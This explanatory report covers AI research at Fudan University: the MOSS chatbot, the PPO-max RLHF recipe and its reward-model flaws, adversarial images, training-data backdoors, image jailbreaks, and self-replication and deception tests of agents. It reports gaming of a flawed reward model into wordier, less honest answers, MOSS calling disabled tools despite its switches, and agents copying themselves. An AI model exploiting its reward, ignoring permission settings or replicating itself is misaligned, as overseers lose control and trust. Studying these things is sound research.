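# Fudan University's research on RLHF, trustworthy multimodal AI and frontier risk

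## Fudan's research groups and the ideas their work rests on

Fudan University is a public university in Shanghai, founded in 1905. Several of its computer-science laboratories study how AI systems go wrong. Their research covers how a chatbot can learn unwanted behaviour while people train it to be helpful, how an attacker can fool a system that interprets images, how to recognise a forged video, and what a language model might do with control of a computer. Abroad, Fudan's best-known result in this area is probably a December 2024 report in which one group claimed that AI systems could make working copies of themselves without human help. Three other groups at Fudan work on rather different problems.

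### The four laboratories

Wu Lide founded Fudan NLP Lab, which counts itself among the earliest in China to work on natural language processing (NLP), the use of computers to process human language. The lab has worked for more than 40 years, mostly on search, question answering and social media analysis. It also released FudanNLP, a toolkit for Chinese text that it calls the country's first open-source system of its kind. Four of the seven teachers the lab lists are most relevant to this report: professors Xuanjing Huang, Xipeng Qiu and Qi Zhang, and associate professor Tao Gui. They built MOSS, an early Chinese chatbot, and they study what happens inside the process of training a model to please people. All four still publish together, and their names come last in the author list of *VRPO* (Zhu, Dou, Xi and colleagues, 2026), a paper on training language models when the feedback contains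 errors.

Yu-Gang Jiang founded Fudan's vision group, the Fudan Vision and Learning Laboratory. The lab works mainly on video and image understanding, and some of its techniques have been used to find defects in high-speed railway lines. Trustworthy machine learning is one of its several fields. According to Jiang's Fudan staff page, *姜育刚 JIANG, Yugang*, he headed the School of Computer Science from 2018 to 2021 and has been a vice president of the university since December 2023. The lab member whose work is closest to AI safety is Xingjun Ma, an associate professor who came to Fudan from Australia. On his homepage, *mind and universe in Atlantean language*, Ma says he aims to develop algorithms that are secure, robust, explainable, privacy-preserving and fair, which is a reasonable working definition of what this group means by "trustworthy AI". Jingjing Chen, an associate professor in the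 School of Computer Science, often writes with Jiang, and the lab lists their joint work among its papers. Chen's own page, *Jingjing Chen*, says she was previously a research fellow in Singapore.

Xinpeng Zhang, Zhenxing Qian and Sheng Li run the Multimedia and Artificial Intelligence Security laboratory, or Fudan MAS. The group reports more than 400 papers in its *Team Introduction*. It specialises in data hiding, which means putting a signal into a picture or recording that people don't notice but a program can read. The group's *Multimedia Forensics* divides the detection of forged images into passive and proactive methods. Passive methods look for traces of editing or generation in an image of unknown origin. In proactive methods, the owner hides a signal in the image before publishing it, and later damage to the signal reveals tampering. Proactive methods can be much more reliable,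 but they only work on images that were prepared in advance.

Min Yang leads the remaining group, the System Software and Security Lab, which comes from ordinary computer security. His homepage, *Min Yang 杨 珉*, lists well over a decade of papers on Android apps, flaws in the Linux kernel, mobile gambling scams and programs that secretly mine cryptocurrency on other people's machines. Papers on AI models run through the list from about 2020, and many of them likewise demonstrate ways to break systems that people use or might soon use. Mi Zhang is a professor and, according to Fudan University, head of the lab's Whitzard AI team. Xudong Pan writes in *Dr. Xudong Pan 潘旭东 博士* that he took his doctorate under Yang and Zhang in 2023 and then joined the lab as an assistant professor. The lab also publishes tools for others to use. Its Chinese-language site, 系统软件与安全实验室, has a safety ranking of general-purpose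 language models, a set of test questions tied to China's national standard, and a security leaderboard for programs that browse the web on a user's behalf.

The four laboratories are separate, with different leaders and different ways of supporting their claims, and none presents its work as part of a joint safety programme with the others. But they have some links. dblp, a computer science bibliography, lists a 2025 robotics paper with both Qiu and Jiang among its authors. That spring the university also opened an Institute of Trustworthy Embodied Artificial Intelligence ("embodied" AI means robots and other systems that act in the physical world). Jin (2025), in *Shanghai's Fudan University Sets Up New Embodied AI Institute*, reported that it would bring together researchers in vision, language, robotics, control systems and the ethics of technology. The institute is the closest thing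 Fudan has to a shared institution for this work, but it focuses on robots, and the research on chatbots and self-replication developed outside it. A finding attributed to "Fudan researchers" therefore nearly always comes from one of the four laboratories, using its own methods, and the other three may have no view on it.

### How developers make a language model

A language model is a program that takes some text and calculates how likely each word in its vocabulary is to come next. (Strictly, it uses tokens, which are words or pieces of words.) After "The capital of France is", a decent model puts nearly all the probability on "Paris". The program picks a word, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation, and it can produce an entire essay this way. The calculation is a neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic whose result depends on millions or billions of adjustable numbers.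 Training sets these numbers automatically, usually in stages.

Pre-training comes first. Developers run enormous amounts of text through the model and, at each word, slightly adjust the numbers inside it to make the word that actually came next more likely. The model learns grammar and many facts this way, since both help it predict the next word. But at this stage it only continues text. If a user types "How long should I boil an egg?", it may well continue with "And how long for a duck egg?", because questions on web pages often come in lists.

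Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) deals with most of that by training the model further on example answers that people wrote or chose. After training on thousands of questions paired with helpful replies, the model answers the egg question with a time in minutes.

The third stage, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), relies on people finding it much easier to compare two answers than to write a perfect one. Annotators see two answers to the same question and pick the better one. For instance, one answer might tell a man with chest pain to lie down, and the other might tell him to call an ambulance. A second model, the reward model, learns from many such choices to give any answer a single score. The language model then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

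The reward model's score only approximates what people want. If the annotators slightly preferred longer answers, the reward model will learn that preference, and a language model trained hard against its scores may end up padding everything it writes. Fudan's language researchers call it "pattern collapse" when a model settles into fixed kinds of answer that score high without being better. Much of their work on RLHF aims to detect this early or prevent it.

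### Agents, and models that see

An agent is a language model combined with a program, called scaffolding, that lets the model plan, run commands and read the results. If a user asks an agent to free up space on a laptop, the model might write a command that lists the largest files. The scaffolding runs the command and adds the output to the text the model reads, and the model then writes another command to delete some old videos. Because the scaffolding carries out the model's commands, an agent with poor judgement can delete files the user wanted to keep, while a chatbot could only give bad advice. In the self-replication experiments, Yang's group tested whether an agent, on a computer it could control, could start a separate running copy of itself.

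A vision-language model takes images and text as input and answers in text, so a user can photograph the inside of a fridge and ask what to cook. In a common design, one network turns the picture into lists of numbers, which the language model processes more or less as if they were words. Attackers can therefore use images as well as text. If developers have taught a model to refuse dangerous requests mostly with typed examples, it may refuse a typed request but answer a photograph of the same sentence. A jailbreak is an input, whether text, image or both, that makes a model produce content its safety training was meant to prevent.

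### How a small change misleads a model

Jailbreaks often look odd to a human reader, but computer vision researchers have worried for longer about attacks that people can't see. For example, an attacker can take a photograph of a cat that a model labels correctly and change the brightness of every pixel by an amount too small to notice, so that the model labels it "toaster". Researchers call such a picture an adversarial example. It works roughly because the model adds up evidence from a very large number of pixels. Each change has little effect alone, but the attacker chooses whether to brighten or darken each pixel so that all the changes push the model towards the same wrong answer. Random noise of the same strength would normally not change the label, because its effects mostly cancel out.

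To choose the directions precisely, the attacker needs access to the model's internal numbers, which companies often keep private. But a picture that fools one model often fools another that the attacker has never examined, a property known as transferability. Jiang, Chen and others in the vision group work on making attacks transfer better. The usual defence of such work is that nobody can judge how robust a private system is without strong attacks to try on it. This seems right, but people who want to do harm can also use published attacks.

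An attacker can also interfere earlier, by tampering with the data a model learns from. Suppose someone adds a few hundred pictures of stop signs to a training set, each with a small yellow square in the corner and the false label "speed limit". The trained model reads normal stop signs correctly and passes its tests, but when a real stop sign has a yellow sticker on it, the model reads a speed limit. This is called a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that someone plants in a model during training and later sets off with a chosen trigger. The trigger can also be the style of a sentence, which is much harder to search for than a yellow square. Pan, Mi Zhang, Yang and colleagues published a backdoor of this kind for language models in 2022.

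The same kind of tampering can also protect people. Someone who posts family photographs online may not want a company to train a face-recognition system on them. She can alter the photographs almost invisibly so that a model trained on them learns little of use, typically because it learns an easy pattern added by the alteration instead of the faces. Researchers call such pictures unlearnable examples.

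### Reading an attack success rate

Papers on all these attacks tend to report the attack success rate, the share of attempts that produce the unwanted output. If a jailbreak works on 90 of 100 forbidden questions, the rate is 90%.

The precision of a reported success rate depends on the number of trials. Nine successes in ten attempts and 900 in a thousand both come to 90%, but if the attempts are independent, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 55% to nearly 100% for the first and from about 88% to 92% for the second. A ten-trial experiment can show that something is possible, but it gives little information about how often it happens. The reported rate also depends on what counts as one attempt. If an attack has a one-in-five chance of working on each try, and researchers allow ten tries per question and count the question as broken when any of them succeeds, they will report a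 rate of about 89% for the same attack.

Someone or something must then judge whether each attack succeeded. A simple judge is a program that searches the answer for phrases such as "I'm sorry" and counts every answer without them as a success. If the question was about picking locks, this program would count "Sure! First, find a lock" as a success, though a human expert would see that the answer wouldn't help a burglar. Many papers now use another language model as the judge, which is quicker than a human and less crude than a list of phrases. But it makes its own mistakes, and two judges can give quite different success rates for the same answers. A careful paper will report how often its judge agreed with people. It will also report how often the model gave the unwanted output without an attack, since the jailbreak didn't cause the model to answer questions it would have answered anyway.

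### From 2020 to 2026

The groups' work on these problems overlaps in time more than in content.

- 2020: Chen, Ma and Jiang, with two co-authors, presented WildDeepfake, a dataset of deepfakes from the internet. (A deepfake is an image, video or recording in which AI has forged a person's face or voice.) In the same year the security lab published *Privacy Risks of General-Purpose Language Models*, which 系统软件与安全实验室 credits to Pan, Mi Zhang, Shouling Ji and Yang. This was more than two years before ChatGPT.
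- 2023: Qiu's team put MOSS online in February. In July the language group published its first long report on RLHF, about proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement-learning algorithm that limits how far each update can move the model. Mi Zhang, Pan and Yang followed in November with JADE, a platform that uses linguistics to produce safety tests for language models.
- 2024: The language group's second RLHF report, on reward models, came out in January. Pan, Yang and two colleagues released the first self-replication paper in December.
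- 2025: A second self-replication paper appeared in March, and in April the same lab published OpenDeception, a test of whether AI systems deceive people in open-ended conversation.
- 2026: In January the embodied-AI institute hosted the unveiling of a Shanghai key laboratory for robots that combine several senses, as the Fudan Vision and Learning Laboratory announced. MOSS gained a vision-language relative, MOSS-VL, whose code the developers opened in early April, according to 上海创智学院 (the Shanghai Innovation Institute), which works on it with Fudan's OpenMOSS team. The year's papers include *VRPO* from the language group and, from Ma, Jiang and colleagues, a method called NAP-Tuning for making vision-language models harder to fool with adversarial images.

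## MOSS, a university chatbot launched, withdrawn and opened

On 20 February 2023, less than three months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Xipeng Qiu's team at Fudan NLP Lab launched a chatbot on a public website. The team named it MOSS, after the quantum computer in *The Wandering Earth II*, a Chinese science-fiction film released while they were building it. The announcement drew tens of millions of hits on the social network Weibo, and the chatbot's website crashed within hours.

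### The launch and the apology

The team apologised on Tuesday in a statement quoted in Arab News' *China Fudan University team apologises after ChatGPT-style platform crashes hours after launch* (2023). It said it didn't have the computing resources for so much traffic and, as an academic group, lacked engineering experience. It also played down its own comparison with ChatGPT from the day before, calling MOSS "still a very immature model" and saying a university lab couldn't produce a model close to ChatGPT in ability.

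The team then closed the site to the general public and admitted testers by invitation only. TechNode reported that the crash had forced the lab to set up a waiting list. But *Fudan University Releases China's First ChatGPT-Like Bot for Public Testing* (Qian, 2023) already described invitation codes and a waiting list on 21 February, so the team may have meant to limit access from the start. According to Qi Zhang of the same lab, the team opened MOSS mainly to gather data from real users, and eventually collected about 100,000 prompts.

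In early March the developers talked more openly about MOSS's flaws. Qiu said it differed from ChatGPT most in its number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network), which was about a tenth of ChatGPT's. It also had far fewer conversations with users to learn from. As a result, it made more mistakes on factual questions. Tianxiang Sun, the doctoral student who led the development, said in Shine's *Fudan's ChatGPT-like chatbot 'achieves fundamental functions'* (2023) that the answers were uneven in quality, especially in Chinese.

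The claim that MOSS is a tenth the size of ChatGPT is uncertain. The press compared MOSS's 16 billion parameters with 175 billion for ChatGPT, but 175 billion is the size of GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model. The MOSS team's technical paper lists ChatGPT's size as unknown.

In a campus newspaper interview, Fudan University's *复旦团队发布MOSS模型，研究成果将开源* (2023), Qiu argued that people should judge MOSS by how well it understands and reasons, because developers can add facts later with more data or a search engine. That view is reasonable for research, but it would have reassured MOSS's users less, since more than half of the prompts the team collected were open questions, where a user mostly needs the facts to be right.

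Early users also found that MOSS was better in English than in Chinese. TechNode reported that the research team attributed this to the underlying model's training data, which contained over 300 billion English words but only about 30 billion Chinese ones. The January version had been trained on almost no Chinese. Shortly before the Lunar New Year, Sun typed a question in Chinese, and the model answered it correctly in English. Qiu told the campus paper he was too excited to sleep that night.

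### Three versions

Reports on MOSS often treat quite different models as one. EEPW's *复旦开源首个「中国版ChatGPT」MOSS!* (2023), which draws on Sun's account, distinguishes an internal January model, the February model that crashed, and the April model that anyone could download.

| | OpenChat 001 (January) | MOSS 002 (February) | MOSS 003 (April) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | internal test | website, then invitation | free download |
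| Chinese text in pre-training | almost none | about 30 billion tokens | about 100 billion tokens |
| Training conversations | about 400,000 | about 1.16 million | about 1.1 million, plus examples of tool use |
| OpenAI model that wrote them | text-davinci-003 | text-davinci-003 | gpt-3.5-turbo; text-davinci-003 for tool use |
| Tools | none | none | search, calculator, equation solver, image generator |

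There were rumours that the team had distilled MOSS from ChatGPT, meaning that it had trained MOSS to imitate ChatGPT's answers. Sun replied that MOSS 002 finished training before OpenAI released gpt-3.5-turbo, the ChatGPT model available to outside programmers. This is a good answer for the February model, although that model learned from more than a million conversations generated by an older OpenAI model. The April model learned from gpt-3.5-turbo's conversations, so "distilled" seems a fair description of it.

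### How the team built the April model

The team built MOSS by continuing the pre-training of CodeGen, an openly available model for writing computer code. Its size of 16 billion parameters was a compromise. The team believed that a model needed more than 10 billion parameters to follow instructions well, but it also wanted MOSS to be small enough to fine-tune on a single machine with eight graphics processors.

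*MOSS*, the technical paper published by Sun, Zhang and colleagues in 2024, gives the training text as about 680 billion tokens: 360 billion of English, 220 billion of program code and 100 billion of Chinese. According to the download page, OpenMOSS's *moss-moon-003-sft*, the team started with CodeGen, an already trained model, and trained it further on 100 billion Chinese and 20 billion English tokens. If this is right, more than four fifths of the training text had been used before Fudan began, and the team's main contribution at this stage was the Chinese text.

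The team couldn't afford to pay people to write example answers for supervised fine-tuning, so it had OpenAI's models write them. It started with 188 handwritten prompts, showed text-davinci-003 a few at a time and asked for more, which produced over a million new prompts. It then had the same model write whole conversations, playing both the user and an assistant called MOSS. The instructions gave MOSS a birthday (7 February 2023) and described it as fond of lists and always polite. The resulting model was good enough to put online.

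After the public test, the team picked about 10,000 of the real prompts as new starting points and repeated the process with gpt-3.5-turbo. Sun and colleagues claim that this gave the training data the same distribution as what users want, but their figures don't support this very well. Role-playing made up 5% of the users' prompts but 23% of the new conversations, and open questions, which made up 53% of the prompts, have no category of their own in the training data.

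### Helpful, honest and harmless

The team wanted MOSS to be helpful, honest and harmless, aims that many chatbot developers share. The team understood honesty narrowly, mainly as MOSS knowing facts about itself, such as its name and who made it. Fewer than 5,000 of the 1.1 million conversations in the second round dealt with honesty.

Training data for harmlessness was harder to get. A model needs examples of harmful requests to learn to refuse them, and text-davinci-003 was a poor source because OpenAI had trained it to be harmless. For the first round the team instead used some 39,000 prompts that Anthropic had collected from people trying to provoke harmful answers. None of the harmlessness prompts in that round were in Chinese, so the February chatbot, which was meant largely for Chinese users, seems to have learned what to refuse from requests in English.

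The second round added about 75,000 conversations on harmlessness. The fine-tuned MOSS then had the lowest toxicity score of five models, including GPT-3 and Meta's LLaMA, on a standard test that gives a model the beginnings of sentences and measures how offensive its continuations are. This is encouraging, but the test is in English and doesn't measure whether a model will give dangerous instructions when asked.

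The last stage replaced RLHF with something cheaper. The team considered PPO, the usual algorithm, hard to tune and expensive, because it keeps several extra models running. Its alternative, preference-aware training, worked as follows:

- The team took 113,000 conversations and collected six versions of the final reply to each, from five OpenAI models of varying quality and from MOSS.
- GPT-4 compared the replies in pairs and chose the better one each time, so the "human" preferences came from an AI.
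- A preference model, which does the job of a reward model, learned to predict GPT-4's choices and gave scores to 100,000 of MOSS's training replies.
- The team put a quality label from 0 to 100 in front of each of these replies and fine-tuned MOSS on the labelled text. In use, the program always supplies the label 100, and MOSS continues with the sort of reply that followed this label in training.

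The preference model matched GPT-4's choice in 96.6% of the validation pairs. Sun and colleagues attribute this to the large differences in quality between the six models. They are surely right, because even strong OpenAI models had trouble picking the better of two replies from a single model. The 96.6% is therefore weak evidence that the preference model could separate two decent answers. Still, the finished MOSS did about as well as a version the team trained with PPO on the same prompts, and both beat the model from the previous stage.

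Sun and colleagues also tested the model from before this last stage on 1,200 real prompts kept out of training. It beat gpt-3.5-turbo on 27% of them, tied on 32% and lost on 41%. It won about 71% of the time against the model from the first round, so the work after February helped. The researchers don't say who or what judged these comparisons, and a different judge could change the results somewhat.

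### Tools and switches

MOSS 003 could use a search engine, a calculator, an equation solver and an image generator. If a user asked for the perimeter of a pentagon, for example, the model first wrote a short internal note that the question required a calculation, then a command for the calculator. The software around the model ran the command, and MOSS used the result to write its answer. A few lines of text at the start of the conversation listed each tool as "enabled" or "disabled", so the user could switch tools off.

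The model didn't always follow the switches. On questions that called for the calculator, it used the tool 89% of the time when the text allowed it and still tried to 29% of the time when the text forbade it. For the search engine, the figures were 99% and 4%. Sun and colleagues say this isn't a problem, since the scaffolding can ignore a forbidden command. That's true as long as the scaffolding controls which commands run, but a developer couldn't rely on the written instruction alone to block the calculator.

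MOSS also often failed to use a tool when it needed one, calling the equation solver on only 52% of the questions that required it. Accuracy rose considerably when the tools were on, but the model sometimes passed them the wrong values or made poor use of the search results.

### What the team released

Qiu had promised to release MOSS by the end of March, but the date slipped to mid-April. Shanghai Daily's *Fudan's ChatGPT-like bot MOSS to be open source in mid-April* (2023) reported that he described open source as a possible "China path" for the field. He argued that Chinese firms had less money and data than OpenAI and were wasting both by duplicating each other's work. If they shared a base model, each could concentrate on its own area, such as medicine or education.

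The April release contained the base model, the fine-tuned model and a version that could use the tools, along with compressed copies. The smallest copy could run on one Nvidia 3090, a gaming graphics card. The code was released under the Apache 2.0 licence, which permits almost any use, and the data under a non-commercial Creative Commons licence. The model weights were released under the GNU AGPL 3.0, which requires people who run a modified version as an online service to share their changes. Companies could use the models for free but had to sign a form first.

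The release left out parts that matter for safety research. The download page lists the preference model and the final MOSS trained with it as coming "in the near future". The team describes this final version as safer and more factual. At first, the team posted only a small sample of the April conversations. The Chinese text used in pre-training was private, so outsiders could run, probe and retrain MOSS but couldn't rebuild it from scratch.

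Some people built on MOSS. The download page links to a project that connected it to video and to a web interface contributed by an outside programmer. A company could also run the model on its own machines without sending data to anyone, which was Qiu's main argument for a small model. RepositoryStats' *OpenMOSS / MOSS* later counted 11,992 stars (bookmarks from users of the code-sharing site GitHub) and 1,151 copies of the code. These numbers show a lot of interest, though adding a star takes only one click. The lab kept the name for MOSS-RLHF, its code for reinforcement learning from human feedback.

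### Was MOSS the first Chinese ChatGPT?

ChatYuan, a chatbot from a company in Hangzhou, went public on 3 February, 17 days before MOSS. According to Global Voices' *Will Chinese advanced AI chatbots survive China's online censorship?* (2023), ChatYuan closed six days after its launch with a notice that it had broken regulations, after users had shared its gloomy remarks on the Chinese economy. State media were therefore wrong to call MOSS the first Chinese rival to ChatGPT, and Lin (2023), in *China's first ChatGPT-like software to be made open source*, was wrong to call it China's first large conversational language model. ChatYuan was offline when MOSS appeared, which may be why so many reporters overlooked it.

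Fudan University's newspaper later described MOSS as the first open-source large model in the country. This is also doubtful, because the comparison of open models in the team's technical paper dates ChatGLM, another Chinese chatbot, to 13 March, a month before anyone could download MOSS. The same comparison dates MOSS to 20 February, the day of the public test. Qiu's OpenMoss Lab now makes the milder claim that MOSS was "one of the earliest open-source conversational LLMs in China", which the dates support.

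### OpenMOSS since 2023

Qiu's team now works as OpenMOSS, a research group under the Shanghai Innovation Institute that collaborates closely with Fudan and a company called MOSI Intelligence. Much of its recent work is on speech. *MOSS-Speech* (2025) describes a model meant to answer spoken questions in speech without first composing the answer as text. To adapt written answers for its training data, the developers gave instructions to cut them to around 200 words and discard any that depended on a table or formula. *MOSS-TTSD* (2026) describes a model that turns a script into spoken dialogue, and *MOSS-TTS Technical Report* (2026), with Qiu as adviser, covers a more general system for reading text aloud. According to the institute, these speech models can also copy a particular person's voice, which is useful for audiobooks but also for fraud.

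The group's interpretability work, which tries to find out what a network's internal numbers represent, bears more directly on safety. This is difficult because a single number usually helps represent many unrelated ideas. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that re-expresses those numbers as a long list of "features", of which only a few are active at once. Ideally, each feature then matches something a person can name, such as legal language or a mention of Shanghai. OpenMOSS publishes its code for training these autoencoders, and its Llama Scope project applied them throughout Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta. Researchers hope to one day spot a harmful tendency inside a model before it shows up in the answers. However, a feature that looks meaningful may have little influence on what the model writes, so researchers also have to change the feature and see whether the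 output changes.

MOSI, the team's spin-off, launched the speech family in February 2026. In 2023 Qiu had told the campus paper that he wanted his group to remain a research body not driven by profit that would share its results with academics for free and open them to industry. The company commercialises the same research. In December 2025 Fudan agreed to license and transfer 17 patents and patent applications to MOSI for 17.5 million yuan, payable in instalments. The university had received 2 million yuan by 29 May 2026, when its technology transfer centre posted a notice on how it would divide the money among the inventors.

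## PPO-max and stable reinforcement learning from human feedback

By mid-2023, OpenAI and Anthropic had shown that reinforcement learning from human feedback could make a chatbot more helpful and less harmful, but academic groups struggled to reproduce these results. Training runs often failed, each failure wasted expensive computing, and there was little open code to learn from. Fudan's own MOSS team had settled for a cheaper method that spring because it considered PPO too hard to tune.

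In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I*, released in July 2023, Zheng, Dou and colleagues tried to work out which details of PPO determine whether a training run succeeds. Most of the team belonged to Fudan's language group, a few worked at ByteDance, and some had also built MOSS. They tested about a dozen settings and combined the ones that worked into a recipe called PPO-max.

### The four models

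PPO treats each token that the model writes as a separate decision. Training keeps four language models in memory at once:

- The policy is the model in training. It writes the answers.
- The reward model gives each finished answer a score.
- The value model, or critic, predicts at every token how much reward the rest of the answer will bring.
- The reference model is a frozen copy of the model from supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The algorithm compares the policy with it to measure how far the policy has drifted.

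In Fudan's main experiments, each of the four models had about 7 billion parameters. The policy and the reference model began as copies of the same SFT model, and the value model began as a copy of the reward model. At two bytes per parameter, the four take up about 56 gigabytes before training starts. Training the policy and the value model takes several times their own size in additional memory, because the training program stores extra numbers for each parameter it adjusts. The team used machines with eight 80-gigabyte A100 graphics processors each. *Efficient RLHF* (2023), which looked for ways to save memory, left out experiments with full PPO training because of their "extreme cost".

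### One update, worked through

The reward model scores only the finished answer, but PPO adjusts the probability of every token in it. PPO therefore needs an estimate of how much each token helped, called the advantage.

Suppose a man writes that he has chest pain and the policy answers "Call an ambulance", with each word counting as one token. The reward model gives this answer 1.2. (All the numbers in this example are invented, except for two of Fudan's settings.) The algorithm first subtracts a KL penalty at each token:

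$$r_t = \text{score}_t - \eta \log \frac{\pi(\text{token}_t)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(\text{token}_t)}$$

The score is zero except at the last token. π is the policy's probability for the token, and π with the label SFT is the reference model's. The average of this logarithm over the policy's own answers is the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. The number η sets the strength of the penalty. If the policy gives "Call" a probability of 0.30 and the reference model gives it 0.20, then with Fudan's η of 0.05 the penalty is 0.05 × log 1.5, or about 0.02.

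Next, the algorithm compares the value model's predictions before and after each token:

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

Here V is the prediction and γ discounts later rewards. Most people set γ to 1 for language models. If the value model predicted a reward of 0.50 before "Call" and 0.80 after it, the word raised the expected reward by 0.30. Subtracting the penalty leaves 0.28.

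The value model may be wrong, though, so the algorithm also counts what happened later in the answer, with less and less weight. This is generalised advantage estimation (GAE):

$$\hat{A}_t = \delta_t + \gamma\lambda\,\delta_{t+1} + (\gamma\lambda)^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \dots$$

When λ is 0, the estimate relies entirely on the value model's next prediction, which keeps it steady but makes it biased if the value model is poor. When λ is 1, it uses the reward the answer actually received, which is unbiased but very noisy. Fudan used 0.9, which gives these figures:

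| Word | SFT probability | Policy probability | Reward after penalty | Value before the word | δ | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call | 0.20 | 0.30 | −0.02 | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.61 |
| an | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.36 |
| ambulance | 0.50 | 0.60 | 1.19 | 0.90 | 0.29 | 0.29 |

All three advantages are positive, so the update makes all three words more likely. To limit the size of the step, PPO maximises a clipped objective:

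$$\min\left(\rho_t \hat{A}_t,\ \text{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}_t\right)$$

The ratio ρ is the token's new probability divided by its probability before the update. With a typical ε of 0.2, raising the probability of "Call" from 0.30 to 0.36 lifts the objective from 0.61 to 0.73. Raising it further adds nothing to the objective, so the word's own term no longer drives its probability up. The value model predicted 0.50 at the start of an answer that earned 1.17 in total, so the update raises its prediction.

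The clip compares the policy with its version from just before the update, so it doesn't limit the drift that builds up over many updates. Ten updates that each raise a word's probability by the permitted 20% raise it about sixfold altogether. The KL penalty measures this accumulated drift because it compares the policy with the SFT model it started from.

### Pattern collapse

When the team ran ordinary PPO, the reward rose and the training losses stabilized smoothly, which are usually good signs. But people and GPT-4, comparing the policy's answers with the SFT model's, didn't find them better as the reward increased. The policy had undergone pattern collapse, meaning it had settled on answers that the reward model overrated.

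The distribution of scores kept its shape while training was stable, then grew a long tail of abnormally high scores. Zheng and colleagues argue from this that the best version of the policy probably appears before the collapse, because each kind of question has its own limit on how good an answer can be.

The reward model had flaws that the policy could exploit. In the team's test data, one answer to a question about who the gymnast Zou Kai is gave his correct date and place of birth in a single sentence, while a longer answer made up both. The reward model scored the longer answer much higher. When the request was for a recipe for kleicha, an Iraqi pastry, it scored a reply that confidently called kleicha a kind of porridge above one that asked for more details. A policy trained against this reward model will probably become wordier and less honest as its reward rises.

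Accuracy on held-out comparisons didn't reveal the problem either. A reward model trained for 200 steps was about as accurate as one trained on all the data, but PPO runs that started from it went badly.

The team therefore compared good runs with bad ones and looked for measurements that separated them. It settled on three, none of which depends on the reward model's opinion:

- Perplexity, which measures how unsure the policy is about its next word. A perplexity of 5 roughly means a choice among five equally likely words. It falls when the policy keeps producing the same phrases.
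- The average length of the answers, which rose in collapsed models.
- The KL divergence from the SFT model, which grows as the policy leaves the region where the reward model has seen examples and its scores mean something.

These metrics take little computation at every step, which is a big advantage over human evaluation. However, they work better as an alarm than as a measure of quality, and the team admits that it couldn't reliably use them to rank two models of similar ability. Length and perplexity also moved in much the same way early in every run, including the ones that later turned out well, so someone watching a new run couldn't treat the first change as a sign of collapse.

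### What the team tested

Most of the tests used a Chinese model that the team had fine-tuned on a million instruction examples. PPO training used 20,000 queries for helpfulness and 8,000 for harmlessness. To save time, the team ran most comparisons on a random subset of this data and stopped them once it judged the results sufficient. Because collapse often comes late, a setting that looks stable in a short run can fail in a longer one.

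The first tests dealt with the size of the rewards. Reward scaling, which divides each reward by a running measure of how much rewards vary, made no real difference. Normalising and clipping worked better. This method subtracts the average reward, divides by the standard deviation and cuts off anything beyond a limit. If the average is 2 and the standard deviation is 1.5, a suspicious score of 8 becomes 4, which a limit of 0.3 then cuts to 0.3. An answer with a wrongly inflated score therefore gets no more reward than one slightly above average.

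A limit of 0.3 only delayed the problem. Training looked stable for a while, but the warning measures kept climbing. Looser limits gave higher rewards later in training, but for the reasons above, higher rewards didn't mean better answers. Zheng and colleagues recommend combining a fairly loose limit with another restraint on the policy. They found that clipping the advantages instead had a similar effect but needed more careful tuning. They also advise against combining several such operations, because normalising or clipping the advantages interfered with clipping the value model's loss.

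The KL penalty was the most important restraint. With a weight of 0.05, training stayed stable for much longer, and the policy recovered late in the run, where earlier versions had collapsed. Anthropic had used a weight of 0.001 and reported no significant effect. If training doubled the probability of every token in a 200-token answer, the penalties would total about 7 points of reward at a weight of 0.05 and about 0.14 at 0.001.

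The comparison is less clear than these numbers suggest, because a penalty is only large or small relative to the reward. *AlpacaFarm* (2023), a framework for testing RLHF methods published two months before Fudan's report, settled on 0.02 for training on human preferences and 0.002 for simulated ones, and cautioned that suitable values depend on the scale of the rewards. Fudan's result probably shows that a strong enough penalty prevents collapse, but it doesn't show that 0.05 is right for anyone else or that Anthropic chose badly.

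As the team raised the weight of the KL penalty, the policy stayed closer to the SFT model and earned less reward. But the team also observed that answers could improve a lot while the KL divergence stayed almost at zero, which suggests that much of the drift in ordinary PPO did not improve the answers.

The other ways of restraining the policy did less well:

- An entropy bonus, which pays the policy for keeping its choices varied, worked only with exact tuning. A change of 10% in one threshold made runs fail, and a successful run had no obvious advantage over the KL penalty.
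- Changing ε in PPO's own clip had little effect and didn't stabilise training as the penalty did.
- PPO normally reuses recent answers and corrects for the policy having changed since it wrote them. The team tried fixing the "old" policy in this correction to the reference model throughout. Combined with the KL penalty, this made training steadier but the final model worse.

*Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) supports the result on clipping, likewise noting that clipping can't keep the probability ratio within its limits. Once a token's ratio has passed the limit, its gradient vanishes, but updates for other tokens change the same parameters and can push the ratio further past the limit.

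The last tests examined how to initialize the value and policy models. A value model usually starts from the reward model, but its task is harder because it must score unfinished answers. The team tried starting it from the SFT model instead and got about the same result. It helped more to pre-train the value model alone until its predictions were good, and then begin updating the policy. Applying PPO directly to a pre-trained model without SFT failed and badly damaged the model's command of language.

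### What PPO-max keeps

The final recipe combines these parts:

- It normalises and clips rewards, using the mean and variance of past rewards.
- It subtracts a KL penalty at each token.
- It starts the value model from the reward model and pre-trains it before the policy begins to change.
- It keeps only a small store of recent answers to learn from.
- It limits the overall size of each update to the parameters (global gradient clipping), though the team saw little difference with or without this.
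- It clips the value model's loss.
- It mixes in some ordinary next-word training on pre-training text, as OpenAI had done in InstructGPT, so that the model forgets less of what it knew.

None of these was new. The contribution was to test them together on a language model and show that the combination ran for 10,000 steps without collapse. The choice of parts isn't fully explained. The appendix lists two combinations of normalising and clipping that converged, and PPO-max uses neither exactly. The KL penalty may make the difference, but the published tests don't isolate its effect. They also compare training curves without giving the spread across repeated runs, so some of the smaller differences between settings could be due to chance.

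### Results, and the comparison with ChatGPT

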